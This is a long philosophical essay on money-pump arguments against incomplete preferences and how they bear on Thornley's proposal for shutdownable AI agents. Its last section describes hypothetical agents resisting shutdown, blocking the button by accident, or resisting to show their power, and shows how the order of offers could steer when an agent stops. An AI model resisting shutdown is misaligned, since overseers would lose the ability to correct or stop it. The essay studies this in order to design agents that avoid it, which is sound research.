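In his chapter on resolute choice, Gustafsson distinguishes six ways an agent might keep to a plan, and argues that none of them defeats money-pump arguments. Five of them need the agent to do something that the rejected-option rule doesn't demand:

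| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its present preferences | Doing so is irrational when the preferences cover everything it cares about |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it had to change them to avoid a loss, they were irrational to begin with |
| It makes itself unable to deviate | This is an extra option that the original decision problem doesn't contain |
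| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast | Such a preference belongs among its overall preferences |
| It cares how it reached an outcome | It is irrational to care for its own sake about keeping to a plan or avoiding a money pump |

Gustafsson's objection to the last approach is the closest to the sunk-cost charge. The economist Mark Machina had defended the relevance of past possibilities with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it but prefers to toss a coin. When her daughter wins, she wants her daughter to have the treat, even though her son can no longer win. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving the treat to the winner is a different outcome from ignoring the toss, and her preference is therefore about her present options.

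The egg and album agent can't use that explanation, because it uses its past only to decide between options that its preferences don't rank. It doesn't think an album is better for having been kept, or that egg+$9 is worse because egg+$10 was once available.

The sixth approach, the Conservative Approach, fits this description. Gustafsson takes it from Rabinowicz. An agent using it follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. Gustafsson accepts that the approach would block his argument if rationality required it, and that an agent may follow it voluntarily without violating Decision-Tree Separability. But he disputes the claim that deviating would be irrational.

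An agent at node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump may have planned to keep egg+$10. It has never preferred that plan to the one that ends with album+$9. It excluded album+$9 at the start only because album+$10 was available. Album+$10 is now gone, so he argues that the agent no longer has that reason to exclude album+$9. Taking album+$9 would make its refusal of album+$10 at node 3 look irrational, but that wouldn't make the choice at node 4 irrational.

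This is the best argument for the objection, and it does show that the agent gains nothing at node 4 by keeping to its plan, because it likes album+$9 no less than egg+$10. The advantage comes from having the policy, since an agent that can rely on itself to refuse album+$9 can safely pass up album+$10 and need not pay at node 1.

Philosophers often reject such appeals to the benefits of a policy because the policy may later require an agent to do what it prefers not to do. Sunk-cost reasoning is harmful for the same reason, since a cinemagoer who stays to get their money's worth has a worse evening than they could have had. But the agent that refuses album+$9 and keeps egg+$10 does not give up an option it prefers. Thornley's proof that the rule never conflicts with strict preferences therefore answers much of the sunk-cost objection, if its assumptions hold.

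This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If Thornley wants to say that taking album+$9 is irrational, he has to explain how an act can be irrational when nothing about its consequences counts against it. He could more easily say that it is sensible for an agent with preferential gaps to adopt the policy, and that an agent with the policy will refuse album+$9. Such an agent would still avoid losses, but this claim doesn't imply that an agent without the policy would be irrational to take album+$9.

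Gustafsson's position also has the awkward consequence that adding a later offer can make a swap irrational even if the agent is certain to refuse that offer. Suppose an agent is certain it will keep the album at node 2 of the two-trade pump, because it always breaks ties in favour of albums. Swapping at node 1 will then get it album+$10, which it likes no less than its egg. Gustafsson would agree that the swap isn't irrational if album+$10 were the only offer, but on his account the offer at node 2 makes it irrational.

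Gustafsson recognises that this may seem puzzling. He answers that none of his four premises concerns what the agent expects to do, so they should be no less plausible when the agent is certain what it will do. He suspects that people find the result odd because they think it would be irrational to break one's own tie-breaking rule, a view that Decision-Tree Separability rules out.

Another explanation leaves separability intact. An agent that was certain it would keep the album and then took egg+$9 had a false belief about what it would choose. In money-pump arguments, a loss that results from ignorance doesn't normally show that the agent is irrational, and Gustafsson accepts that a rational agent can lose to a better-informed exploiter. If the same is true of a loss that results from a reasonable but mistaken prediction of one's own choice, the two swaps need not be irrational, and the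 Irrationality of Single Sourings is too strong. To keep that premise, Gustafsson would have to explain why ignorance of a coming offer excuses a loss but a mistake about one's own future choice doesn't.

### Elga's two bets

A parallel dispute concerns people who can't put an exact probability on an event. The philosopher Adam Elga, whom Gustafsson cites for a principle similar to Rational Decomposition, argued in 2010 that a rational person's probabilities must be exact. He used two bets on the same hypothesis, H:

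- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

A bookmaker offers someone bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Someone who assigns H an exact probability and cares only about average winnings never refuses both. Bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60 per cent, and bet B if it is above 40 per cent, so at least one of them is always worth taking.

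Suppose a person's probability for H covers the whole range from 10 to 80 per cent, and they prefer one gamble to another only if it does at least as well throughout the range and better somewhere in it. The table gives the average winnings at each end of the range.

| Bets taken | H at 10 per cent | H at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A only | $12.50 | −$5 |
| B only | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |
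| Neither | $0 | $0 |

The person has no preference between bet A and no bet, or between bet B and no bet. If they consider each offer separately, they may refuse both and miss a sure $5. This has the structure of the single-sweetening pump, in which the agent loses nothing it had but forgoes a gain.

One reply to Elga is to let the refusal of bet A affect the choice about bet B. A person who refuses bet A has turned down a sure $5, which the two bets together would have paid. Refusing bet B as well would leave the person with nothing, which is worse than $5, so the rejected-option rule requires taking bet B. Bet B on its own isn't worse than a sure $5, because it does better if H is likely.

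Decision-Tree Separability rules out this reply. Someone who has refused bet A faces the same gamble as someone whom the bookmaker offered only bet B, so refusing bet B can't be irrational for one and not the other. The objection has more force here than with the egg. In the two-trade pump, the agent must keep what it holds because of its past. Here, someone who refused an earlier bet must accept one that may lose them $10, although an otherwise identical person without that past could decline it.

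Precautionary backward induction offers a solution that respects separability. Refusing bet A could leave the person with nothing, which is worse than the $5 they might get by accepting it, while no possible result of accepting is worse than any possible result of refusing. So the person must accept bet A. If the bookmaker offers bet B first, the same reasoning requires them to accept bet B. The order of the offers therefore determines which bet they must accept, even though they have no preference between the two bets and the order gives them no evidence about H. Under the rejected-option rule, they may end with bet A, bet B or both, regardless of the order of the offers.

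### Requirements of rationality and predictions about AI

Even a complete defence of Decision-Tree Separability would leave open how AI systems will behave. Thornley points out that philosophers usually conclude from money pumps that rationality requires an agent to satisfy an axiom such as Completeness, while AI safety researchers conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy it. Even if an agent that follows the rejected-option rule breaks some principle of rationality, defending the researchers' prediction also requires showing that capable systems won't follow anything like the rule.

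People usually make that prediction because they expect advanced systems to avoid dominated strategies, but this expectation doesn't support Decision-Tree Separability. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that ignores its past loses a dollar it would have kept by remembering. Pressure to avoid losses might lead to a system with complete preferences, or to one that keeps gaps in its preferences and remembers the options it has rejected. That pressure gives no reason to favor complete preferences unless memory, foresight or the policy itself is resource-intensive or hard to learn.

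Thornley's side therefore also has to show that training would produce the policy, and that the agent would apply it to unfamiliar trades. It would help if Petersen's DSM were easy to learn, but his results concern agents that already follow the rule.

Online objections to Gustafsson sometimes focus on memory. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* says that his argument against cyclic preferences seems to assume agents without memory, and suggests that an agent could look at the full tree. This is a fair criticism of the standard pump, which Gustafsson also finds unconvincing, but it doesn't defeat his better version, in which the coffee drinker knows the full tree and still pays. At the last offer, the drinker strictly prefers three lumps to one, so remembering an earlier plan would help only if it overrode that preference, whereas an agent with a preferential gap has no preference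 to override.

The money-pump argument is weaker against incomplete preferences than against cyclic ones. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge in a footnote that money pumps for incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones for cyclic preferences. They also list a paper by Gustafsson, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

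## Whether the rule ends up closing the gaps

A rule that protects an agent with incomplete preferences could still make it behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose the agent holds egg+$10 and turns down album+$900. Its two utility functions gave it a preferential gap between egg+$10 and any album with less than $1,010. The rejected-option rule now makes it refuse every album with less than $900, so it has a free choice only for albums with between $900 and $1,010. If it then turns down album+$1,000, that range shrinks to between $1,000 and $1,010. Its later choices will look much like those of an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between egg+$10 and album+$1,000.

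Petersen uses "trammelling" for this shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice. Trammelling matters to designers who, like Thornley, want the gap for the behaviour it produces. An agent might also close its gaps all at once if it could gain by doing so, and Wentworth and Lorell argue that it can.

### A committee that gains from a contract

Wentworth once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences is like a committee of utility maximisers in which every member has a veto. The committee swaps what it holds only for something that all its members prefer. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, persuaded him that such a committee would not last, because its members would gain by making contracts with one another. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, develop this argument with themselves as a committee of two that has to share a pizza:

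| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom because both members do. It has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, because David likes anchovy more than both and John likes it less than both. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are therefore related in the same way as egg+$10, egg+$11 and album+$10.

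Before any offers arrive, the members sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Each concession is bad for the member who makes it, but together they take the committee from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members prefer. One member could still lose if his concession applied much more often than the other's, so the members randomize which concessions take effect, with probabilities set so that they are as likely to end up with anchovy as before.

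For example, suppose the committee starts with cheese and gets three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The probabilities balance if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9.

| Final topping | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
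| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract only shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, so both members gain. It also removes the gaps that caused the trouble. If David gives up his veto, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni tie for second. A single utility function can represent either ranking.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of them. Any gap that passes the sweetening test has this form. Once no such cases remain, the agent's options fall into groups that it can rank from worst to best, and it acts as a utility maximiser. They conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

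*Why Not Subagents?* presents its argument as informal and lists the argument's weak points. The main one is that the committee members ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign the contract. The paper suggests that this combination could still be realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process fixes the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead.

### Whether an agent that looks ahead would sign

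Thornley objects that if the committee followed the Caprice Rule and foresaw an offer of pepperoni after anchovy, it would already swap mushroom for anchovy. It would then have no chance of ending up with mushroom, so the contract would improve nothing. If the committee didn't foresee the offer, it wouldn't know that it had missed anything, so it would have no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that you didn't know would win.

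One commenter tried to turn the contract into a money pump by charging the agent a small fee to fill its gap before the single-sweetening pump begins. The agent has reason to pay only if it might otherwise end up with egg+$10. The commenter withdrew the idea after realising that an agent following the Caprice Rule never ends up with that option.

That leaves the designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that completing the preferences can help here, but he thinks it depends on which offers the designer expects. Suppose two pumps are equally likely. In one, the agent can have egg+$10, or take album+$10 and then get an offer of egg+$11. In the other, it can have album+$10, or take egg+$10 and then get an offer of album+$11. The agent sees only the first choice, between egg+$10 and album+$10, and takes the egg with probability p. It misses a sure improvement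 if it takes the egg in the first pump or the album in the second, so the chance of this is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The designer can't lower this by fixing p at 0 or 1, which would happen if the agent preferred one object to the other.

The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the second choice in each pump. Suppose the agent originally tosses a fair coin at every gap. The designer could instead toss one coin in advance to give it one of two complete rankings. In the first, album+$10 lies between egg+$10 and egg+$11. In the second, egg+$10 lies between album+$10 and album+$11. The agent still misses a sure improvement half the time, but it ends up with more money on average:

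| Result | Coin toss at every gap | One of two complete rankings |
|---|---|---|
| egg+$10 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| egg+$11 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| album+$10 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| album+$11 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Wentworth and Lorell predicted this kind of improvement. It comes from the second choice, where the new agent always takes the extra dollar and the old one takes it only half the time. So their argument holds in this example if the agent chooses by tossing coins and can't look ahead.

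Thornley also points out that commitments can help short-sighted agents whose preferences are complete. For instance, an agent that cares only about money should take $9 instead of $10 if doing so usually leads to an offer of $11. He therefore thinks the argument is more about the value of commitment than about gaps.

Wentworth replied that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. He suspected that this happens because small decision trees implicitly give many possible trades zero probability, and he expected the problem to matter less in a larger world with more trades. Neither he nor Thornley worked out such a case.

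Thornley admitted that this indifference is a problem. An agent that prefers x to y normally has a reason to keep that preference, because if someone reversed it, the agent would choose y. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason, because if it came to prefer x, it would choose x, which is acceptable by its present standards. Thornley mentioned an argument by Tim L. Williamson that agents will often want to keep their gaps, because filling them would lead to other choices that look bad from their present point of view. He said that the short version of the argument had not convinced him. An agent that looks ahead and follows the Caprice Rule therefore has no clear reason either to close its gaps or to protect them.

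### Why picking a plan doesn't make it mandatory

Even if an agent never fills its gaps deliberately, the rule might fill them as the agent makes choices. For agents that know their decision tree, Petersen replies with a distinction from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require, and what the agent chooses. When the agent takes egg+$10 over album+$10, its preferences permit both and require neither. If the tree later lets it choose between the same two prospects again, every path still leads to one of them, and the agent may take any path.

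The two-trade pump is a harder case for Petersen. After swapping egg+$10 for album+$10, an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) always refuses egg+$9, as if it preferred the album. Petersen replies that the agent hasn't lost any option by swapping, because egg+$10 ruled out egg+$9 from the start. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which it will reach, but that doesn't mean it had to go that way.

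The same reasoning covers surprises that the agent had assigned some probability. Its plan already includes a response to each of them, so its choice of plan settles what it will do. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes this as a conceptual argument, not a formal result. The argument's conclusion depends on judging permissibility from the start of the tree. At node 2 considered alone, the agent's preferences allow two options but DSM allows only one.

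### Offers the agent never considered

An agent may also receive an offer it had never considered, and so had given no probability. Suppose it believes it faces a single choice between egg+$10 and album+$10, and takes album+$10. Someone then offers it egg+$9. Its original plan didn't cover this offer, and it never compared all three prospects together. Petersen agrees that having to refuse egg+$9 at this point would be a form of trammelling.

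His rule for such cases, Global-DSM, attaches the new decision tree to the old one at the point the agent has reached. The agent chooses among the plans acceptable in the new tree, but rules out any that are worse than something it knew it could have had. For the branches it didn't take, it uses what it believed at the time, because it can't know what surprises they held.

The table shows how this works for an agent that took album+$10 over egg+$10. Each row is a separate case with one unforeseen offer.

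| Unforeseen offer | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| egg+$10 | keep the album or swap | both prospects were acceptable at the start |
| egg+$9 | only keep the album | it knew it could have had egg+$10 |
| egg+$12 | keep the album or swap | it knew of nothing better than either |
| album+$11 | only swap | it prefers album+$11 to what it holds |

The first row illustrates Proposition 7. If the new tree contains no new prospects and no chance events, any choice that was open at the start stays open, because a prospect that is acceptable in a large set is also acceptable in a smaller one. The agent can therefore be offered the same egg and the same album any number of times without having to favour either.

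New prospects can make a choice forced, as in the second row. They can also reveal an earlier mistake if the agent's preferences are not transitive. Take the collector who prefers the 1880 canvas to the 1900 one and the 1900 canvas to the 1920 one, but can't compare the 1880 and 1920 canvases. Offered those two, he may take the 1920 canvas. If the 1900 canvas then turns up unexpectedly, he prefers it to the one he has, but it is worse than the 1880 canvas he passed up. With transitive preferences, he would have taken the 1880 canvas at the start.

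According to Proposition 8, which appears in one version of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* but not in another, transitivity is enough to keep an agent opportunistic when new branches appear in a tree without chance events. The proposition is about ordinary DSM, which the egg and album example suggests is too weak. If the agent applied ordinary DSM to the new tree alone, it could accept egg+$9 after giving up egg+$10. To avoid this, it needs to take the old tree into account, as Global-DSM does.

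Propositions 9 and 10 describe what stays open under Global-DSM, again for transitive preferences and trees without chance events:

- **Proposition 9.** If the agent can't compare any of the available prospects with one another, and no prospect at all is better than any of them, it may choose any of them.
- **Proposition 10.** If prospects divide into comparability classes, there are at least as many prospects between which the choice always stays open as there are classes.

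The proof of Proposition 10 takes the best prospect from each class. Suppose eggs and albums never come with more than $12, so that the best prospects are egg+$12 and album+$12. An agent choosing between them may take either, whatever it has turned down before, because it can't have turned down anything better. With a third kind of object, the agent could take any of the three best prospects. Petersen (2024), in the abstract of a talk at Oxford, describes the result as a limit on how far a complete preference relation could explain the agent's behaviour.

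This guarantee covers only the best prospects. It doesn't ensure that the choice between egg+$10 and album+$10 will stay open, and if there is no largest possible sum of money, no prospect with an egg or an album is the best of its kind. The guarantee also requires that prospects divide cleanly into classes, which they don't under the two utility functions once the sums are large. For example, both functions rank egg+$2,000 above album+$10, so the agent can compare egg+$10 with egg+$2,000 and egg+$2,000 with album+$10, but not egg+$10 with album+$10.

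In one example, the rule closes most of the gaps while the guarantee holds. An agent starts with an egg and a random sum of up to $12. Each day, someone unexpectedly offers to swap what it has for the other object, an album or an egg, and a new random sum in the same range. The agent tosses a coin whenever the rule leaves it free to choose, which happens only when the offer is at least as good as every earlier option with the same object. Ignoring ties, the chance of this is one in three for the third album offered and one in fifty for the fiftieth. Over 100 days, the agent has a free choice only five to eight times on average, and it refuses every other offer.

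By the end, the agent chooses almost as one with complete preferences would. Petersen is right that some choices always stay open, but an agent that keeps meeting unforeseen offers may rarely face one. An agent that foresaw the whole series of offers would do better to wait for the largest sums, and could still choose freely between the best egg and the best album it could get.

### Wentworth's reply that the gaps close at the start

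Wentworth was not satisfied with Petersen's treatment of known trees because he thought that a DSM agent acts as if its preferences were complete once it has picked a plan. In his view, Petersen "just frontloads all the trammelling". He compared Petersen's argument to saying that an agent whose preferences gradually become complete isn't trammelled, because nobody knows in advance which complete preferences it will end up with. Wentworth cared about how the agent behaves after choosing a plan, rather than how many plans it could have chosen.

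Petersen answered that picking a plan doesn't give the agent a new preference. If it can have egg+$10, egg+$11 or album+$10 and takes album+$10, this doesn't show that it prefers album+$10 to egg+$11, because it might take egg+$11 if it faced the same three options again. The set of permissible options is the same before and after the choice. He cares about this set because Thornley's shutdown proposal needs an agent that doesn't mind which of certain outcomes becomes more likely. He agreed that having several permissible options isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown.

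Wentworth then suggested that the two of them meant different things by "preference". Petersen starts with preferences and adds a rule for acting on them. Wentworth was asking about revealed preferences, which an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. *Constructive Decision Theory* makes a related distinction, arguing that a theory of people's tastes should allow for indecision, while a theory of consistent choice need not.

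Petersen replied that behaviour reveals less than the term implies. An agent that picks A over B might prefer A, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap between them. When the results are uncertain, its choice also depends on its beliefs, so an observer can't work out both its preferences and its beliefs from the choice alone. Preferences are useful to know because they help predict what the agent will do next, and someone who infers a preference from a single arbitrary choice will predict badly.

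Wentworth accepted that an agent's choices usually don't settle what its preferences are, but pointed out that some patterns of behaviour do reveal a gap. For example, an agent might pay for a better egg when it has an egg, and for a better album when it has an album, but never pay to exchange one for the other in either direction. If it does this across enough pairs of eggs and albums, no complete ranking can explain its behaviour. Wentworth wanted to know whether DSM agents keep this kind of gap without artificial limits on their abilities or environment.

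DSM alone doesn't guarantee this behaviour. It allows an agent to pay a dollar to swap egg+$100 for album+$99, because the agent has no preference between them. Petersen said he used arbitrary choice only as a test for gaps, and that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements. He took his results as grounds for optimism, but had not yet worked out how an agent that met all the requirements would behave.

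Another commenter on Petersen's post made a similar point using the single-sweetening pump, in which the agent has to make a first swap that it doesn't prefer. Petersen replied, correctly, that the agent could still end up with either egg+$11 or album+$10, but the commenter was asking about the steps along the way. DSM restricts which results the agent may reach, so a gap between two results doesn't stop the agent from moving from one to the other as a means to something better.

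Under Petersen's definition, trammelling does not occur when the agent knows the decision tree, and Wentworth gave no counterexample. Wentworth's own question, about the behaviour an observer would see, is still open.

### Whether an agent with complete preferences could do the same

After an agent has acted, one can always find a complete ranking that would have led to the same actions. One commenter therefore objected that designers might as well "just build that complete agent" instead of one with preference gaps.

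Petersen answers that a ranking may fit one choice but fail to predict the next. His example uses four prospects, A, A+, B and B+, which can stand for egg+$10, egg+$11, album+$10 and album+$11. Suppose the agent first chooses among egg+$10, egg+$11 and album+$10. It may take egg+$11 or album+$10, but not egg+$10. Complete preferences allow exactly these choices only if the agent is indifferent between egg+$11 and album+$10 and prefers both to egg+$10.

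Now the agent chooses from egg+$11, album+$10 and album+$11. It prefers album+$11 to album+$10, so if it were indifferent between album+$10 and egg+$11, it would have to prefer album+$11 to egg+$11.

| Options | Agent with gaps may take | Agent with the complete ranking may take |
|---|---|---|
| egg+$10, egg+$11, album+$10 | egg+$11 or album+$10 | egg+$11 or album+$10 |
| egg+$11, album+$10, album+$11 | egg+$11 or album+$11 | album+$11 |

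The complete ranking wrongly predicts that the agent will never take egg+$11 from the second set.

The commenter asked whether the same is true within a single sequence of choices, and Petersen gave an example. The agent first chooses between egg+$10 and album+$11 and keeps what it takes. It then also gets to choose between egg+$11 and album+$10. It compares the resulting pairs item by item, so one pair is better than another if its items can be matched so that each is at least as good and one is better. There are four possible results:

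- two eggs and $21
- two albums and $21
- one egg, one album and $22
- one egg, one album and $20

The agent may end with any of them except the last, which is worse than the third. A complete ranking that compared pairs in this way could permit all three only if egg+$10 were exactly as good as album+$11, and egg+$11 exactly as good as album+$10. But egg+$11 is better than egg+$10, so album+$10 would have to be better than album+$11, which is impossible for an agent that prefers more money to less.

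The commenter accepted that gaps help predict what an agent will do, but still doubted that they help in designing one. Each of the three results does fit a complete ranking on its own. An agent that strongly favours eggs would take two eggs, one that strongly favours albums would take two albums, and one that cares only about the money would take one of each. A designer who needed only one of these results could build the agent that produces it.

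However, a designer who wants a gap usually wants the agent, across many different offers, to take more money when the object is the same and not to let a dollar more or less decide which object it takes. An agent with a complete ranking can't do both in general. If it is indifferent between egg+$10 and album+$10, an extra dollar on either one decides which it takes. If it prefers the egg, it never takes the album when each comes with $10.

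A designer could more closely imitate an agent with gaps by building an agent that picks among several complete rankings at random. If it picks a new ranking for each unrelated choice, it can take either object, as an agent with gaps can. If it also picks a new one between linked trades, it can lose a dollar in the two-trade pump, so it still needs a record of what it has turned down. If it picks once and keeps that ranking, it avoids the pump, but from then on it is an ordinary agent with complete preferences.

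## What the rule means for AI that accepts shutdown

Thornley wants gaps in an agent's preferences because he thinks such an agent could do useful work without having a reason to resist shutdown. In his design, the gaps are between options with different shutdown times. For example, the agent prefers stopping at noon with five coins to stopping at noon with four, but it has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at midnight, however many coins come with each.

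### Why the gaps lie between stopping times

In the 2024 essay *The shutdown problem*, Thornley looks for preferences that would make an agent shut down when people want it to and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Developers could instead try to deny the agent any means of resisting shutdown, but Thornley thinks this would be difficult and would make agents less useful, because they would lose tools such as web browsers and robot limbs.

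Complete preferences make the problem hard. In a theorem from the same year, Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists six assumptions behind the theorem, including that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent causes or prevents the press depending on whether it prefers what it expects to happen with the press or without it.

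Indifference doesn't solve the problem, because a small reward is enough to end it. Suppose an agent is indifferent between stopping early with five coins and stopping late with five coins. If stopping late earns a sixth coin, the agent prefers to stop late and has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. Nor can the agent be indifferent between every early stop and every late one if it wants more coins. If stopping early with five coins were exactly as good as stopping late with either five or six, then by transitivity the sixth coin would be worth nothing to the agent. With a preferential gap, the agent can want the sixth coin and still have no preference between stopping early and stopping late.

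Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a course of events that ends in shutdown, and its length is the time until then. POST has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

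No improvement to either option would close these gaps, whereas a large enough sum of money would close the gap between the egg and the album. If the agent can also compare any two trajectories of the same length, then trajectories that stop at the same time form their own comparability class.

### Why the agent won't pay to change its chances of shutdown

An agent that chooses randomly between different stopping times might also choose randomly whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that capable agents never choose between guaranteed stopping times, because whatever they do leaves some chance of stopping at any given time. An agent that gave a stopping time zero probability could never revise that estimate, whatever evidence it saw, and would accept absurd bets that it won't stop then.

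The agent chooses between lotteries over stopping times. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if the same stopping times are possible in both, even if their probabilities differ greatly. For example, the agent might have a 1 per cent chance of stopping early if it resists shutdown and a 99 per cent chance if it allows shutdown. These are still same-length lotteries, so POST allows the agent to prefer one to the other.

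To work out what that preference would be, Thornley imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which free flavour you get. You have no preference between the flavours, and the server offers to make one of them more likely if you pay a dollar. You would refuse, because you would be paying to shift probability between outcomes you have no preference between. Thornley expects training to produce the same attitude in competent agents. If a user doesn't mind which of two identical coffees an agent fetches, training will discourage the agent from spending the user's money to influence which one it gets.

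Applied to stopping times, this gives the principle that Thornley calls Neutrality. The agent chooses lottery X over lottery Y if three conditions hold:

1. The same stopping times are possible under both.
2. For every possible stopping time, the agent likes what X gives it at least as much as what Y gives it.
3. For at least one stopping time, it prefers what X gives it.

These conditions don't include the probabilities of the stopping times. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

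| | Chance of early stop | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it gives the agent one more paperclip whenever it stops.

The argument works whenever, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has some way of allowing it that ranks higher under Neutrality. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. He discusses two kinds of exception.

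In the first case, the agent blocks shutdown by accident. For example, it might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes providing several separate ways to shut the agent down.

In the second case, the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects ten paperclips if it resists and stops late, because surviving would show that it was powerful. Resisting is then worse if it stops early and better if it stops late, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. In his example, the agent still resists, but the attempt is nearly harmless because it raises the chance of a late stop only from 10 per cent to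 10.01 per cent.

Neutrality also doesn't settle many ordinary choices. For example, an agent might be able to take $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the agent stops early, and investing is better if it stops late. Thornley therefore extends the principle to Neutrality+. The agent adds up each option's expected utility across the stopping times and picks the option with the highest total, again ignoring how likely each stopping time is. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can adjust the weight of each stopping time during training.

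Neutrality+ ranks every pair of same-length lotteries with finitely many possible stopping times. If Thornley is right that capable agents face only such lotteries, then agents that follow the rule have complete preferences over the options they actually face. Their preferences still have gaps between options that are certain to stop at different times. These gaps matter in training, where they lead the agent to ignore the chance of shutdown.

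### Why the design needs an answer to money pumps

If gaps in an agent's preferences inevitably led to losses, developers would struggle to keep them. Training that rewarded the agent for its coins would penalise each dominated outcome, and the simplest correction might be to make the agent prefer one stopping time to another. An agent that could change its own preferences might make the same correction. Either way, the agent would again have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

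The rejected-option rule offers a different correction. An agent that turned down an early stop with five coins, and then refuses an early stop with four, avoids the loss without ranking early stops against late ones. Training that penalises losses therefore does not push the agent to form such a ranking. An agent that picked a plan at the start and stuck to it could avoid the ranking in the same way.

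### When the record decides the stopping time

The same memory can make the agent more likely to stop at a particular time. In an invented example, an agent first chooses between stopping early with five coins and carrying on. If it carries on, it must choose between stopping early with four coins and stopping late with three. Whenever the rule allows both options, the agent picks one at random with equal probability.

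| Result | Without a record | With the rejected-option rule |
|---|---|---|
| stop early with 5 coins | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| stop early with 4 coins | 1/4 | 0 |
| stop late with 3 coins | 1/4 | 1/2 |

At the second choice, the rule forbids the early stop with four coins because the agent has already turned down an early stop with five, so the agent always picks the late stop. This lowers its overall chance of stopping early from three-quarters to a half.

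The rule doesn't favour late stops in general. An agent that had turned down a late stop with five coins would reject a late stop with four and take an early stop with three. But someone who controlled the order of the offers could influence when the agent stops.

This is awkward for Thornley because he defines preference by behaviour. On his definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses that option, and it chooses at random if it has no preference. So the agent in the example prefers stopping late with three coins to stopping early with four, which violates POST. He could avoid this by defining the agent's preferences by what it would choose with an empty record, but the agent would still always take the late stop.

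Neutrality doesn't prevent the steering here, because it applies only when both options allow the same stopping times. An option where the AI is certain to stop early has no stopping times in common with one where it is certain to stop late.

The result changes if the agent is even slightly unsure when it will stop. Suppose each offer makes one stopping time very likely but leaves a small chance of the other, and gives the same number of coins either way. Under neutrality, the agent then prefers five coins to four and four to three. If it knows the later offers in advance, it takes the five coins at the start and never reaches the choice that its record of rejected options would affect.

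The agent can still be steered if the coins depend on when it stops. Suppose it has turned down one option and unexpectedly has to choose between two others, A and B:

| Option | Coins if early | Coins if late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| A, probably an early stop | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B, probably a late stop | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An agent whose only preferences come from Neutrality has no preference between A and B. It prefers the option it turned down to A, but not to B, so the rule forbids A and the agent takes B. Neutrality alone therefore doesn't stop the record of rejected options from influencing the stopping time.

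Neutrality+ does stop it. Both A and B are worse on the totals than the option the agent turned down. The rule strikes out both, so the agent falls back on its preferences and takes A. The same is true of any agent with complete and transitive preferences over the options it faces. If the rule strikes out one option and leaves another, the agent already prefers the remaining one.

Even under Neutrality alone, the rule can't make the agent resist shutdown when it prefers some available way of allowing shutdown. If the agent has turned down something better than that option, then by transitivity it has also turned down something better than resisting, so the rule rules out both. If no options are left, the agent falls back on its preferences, which favour allowing shutdown. The record of rejected options can still influence which shutdown the agent accepts.

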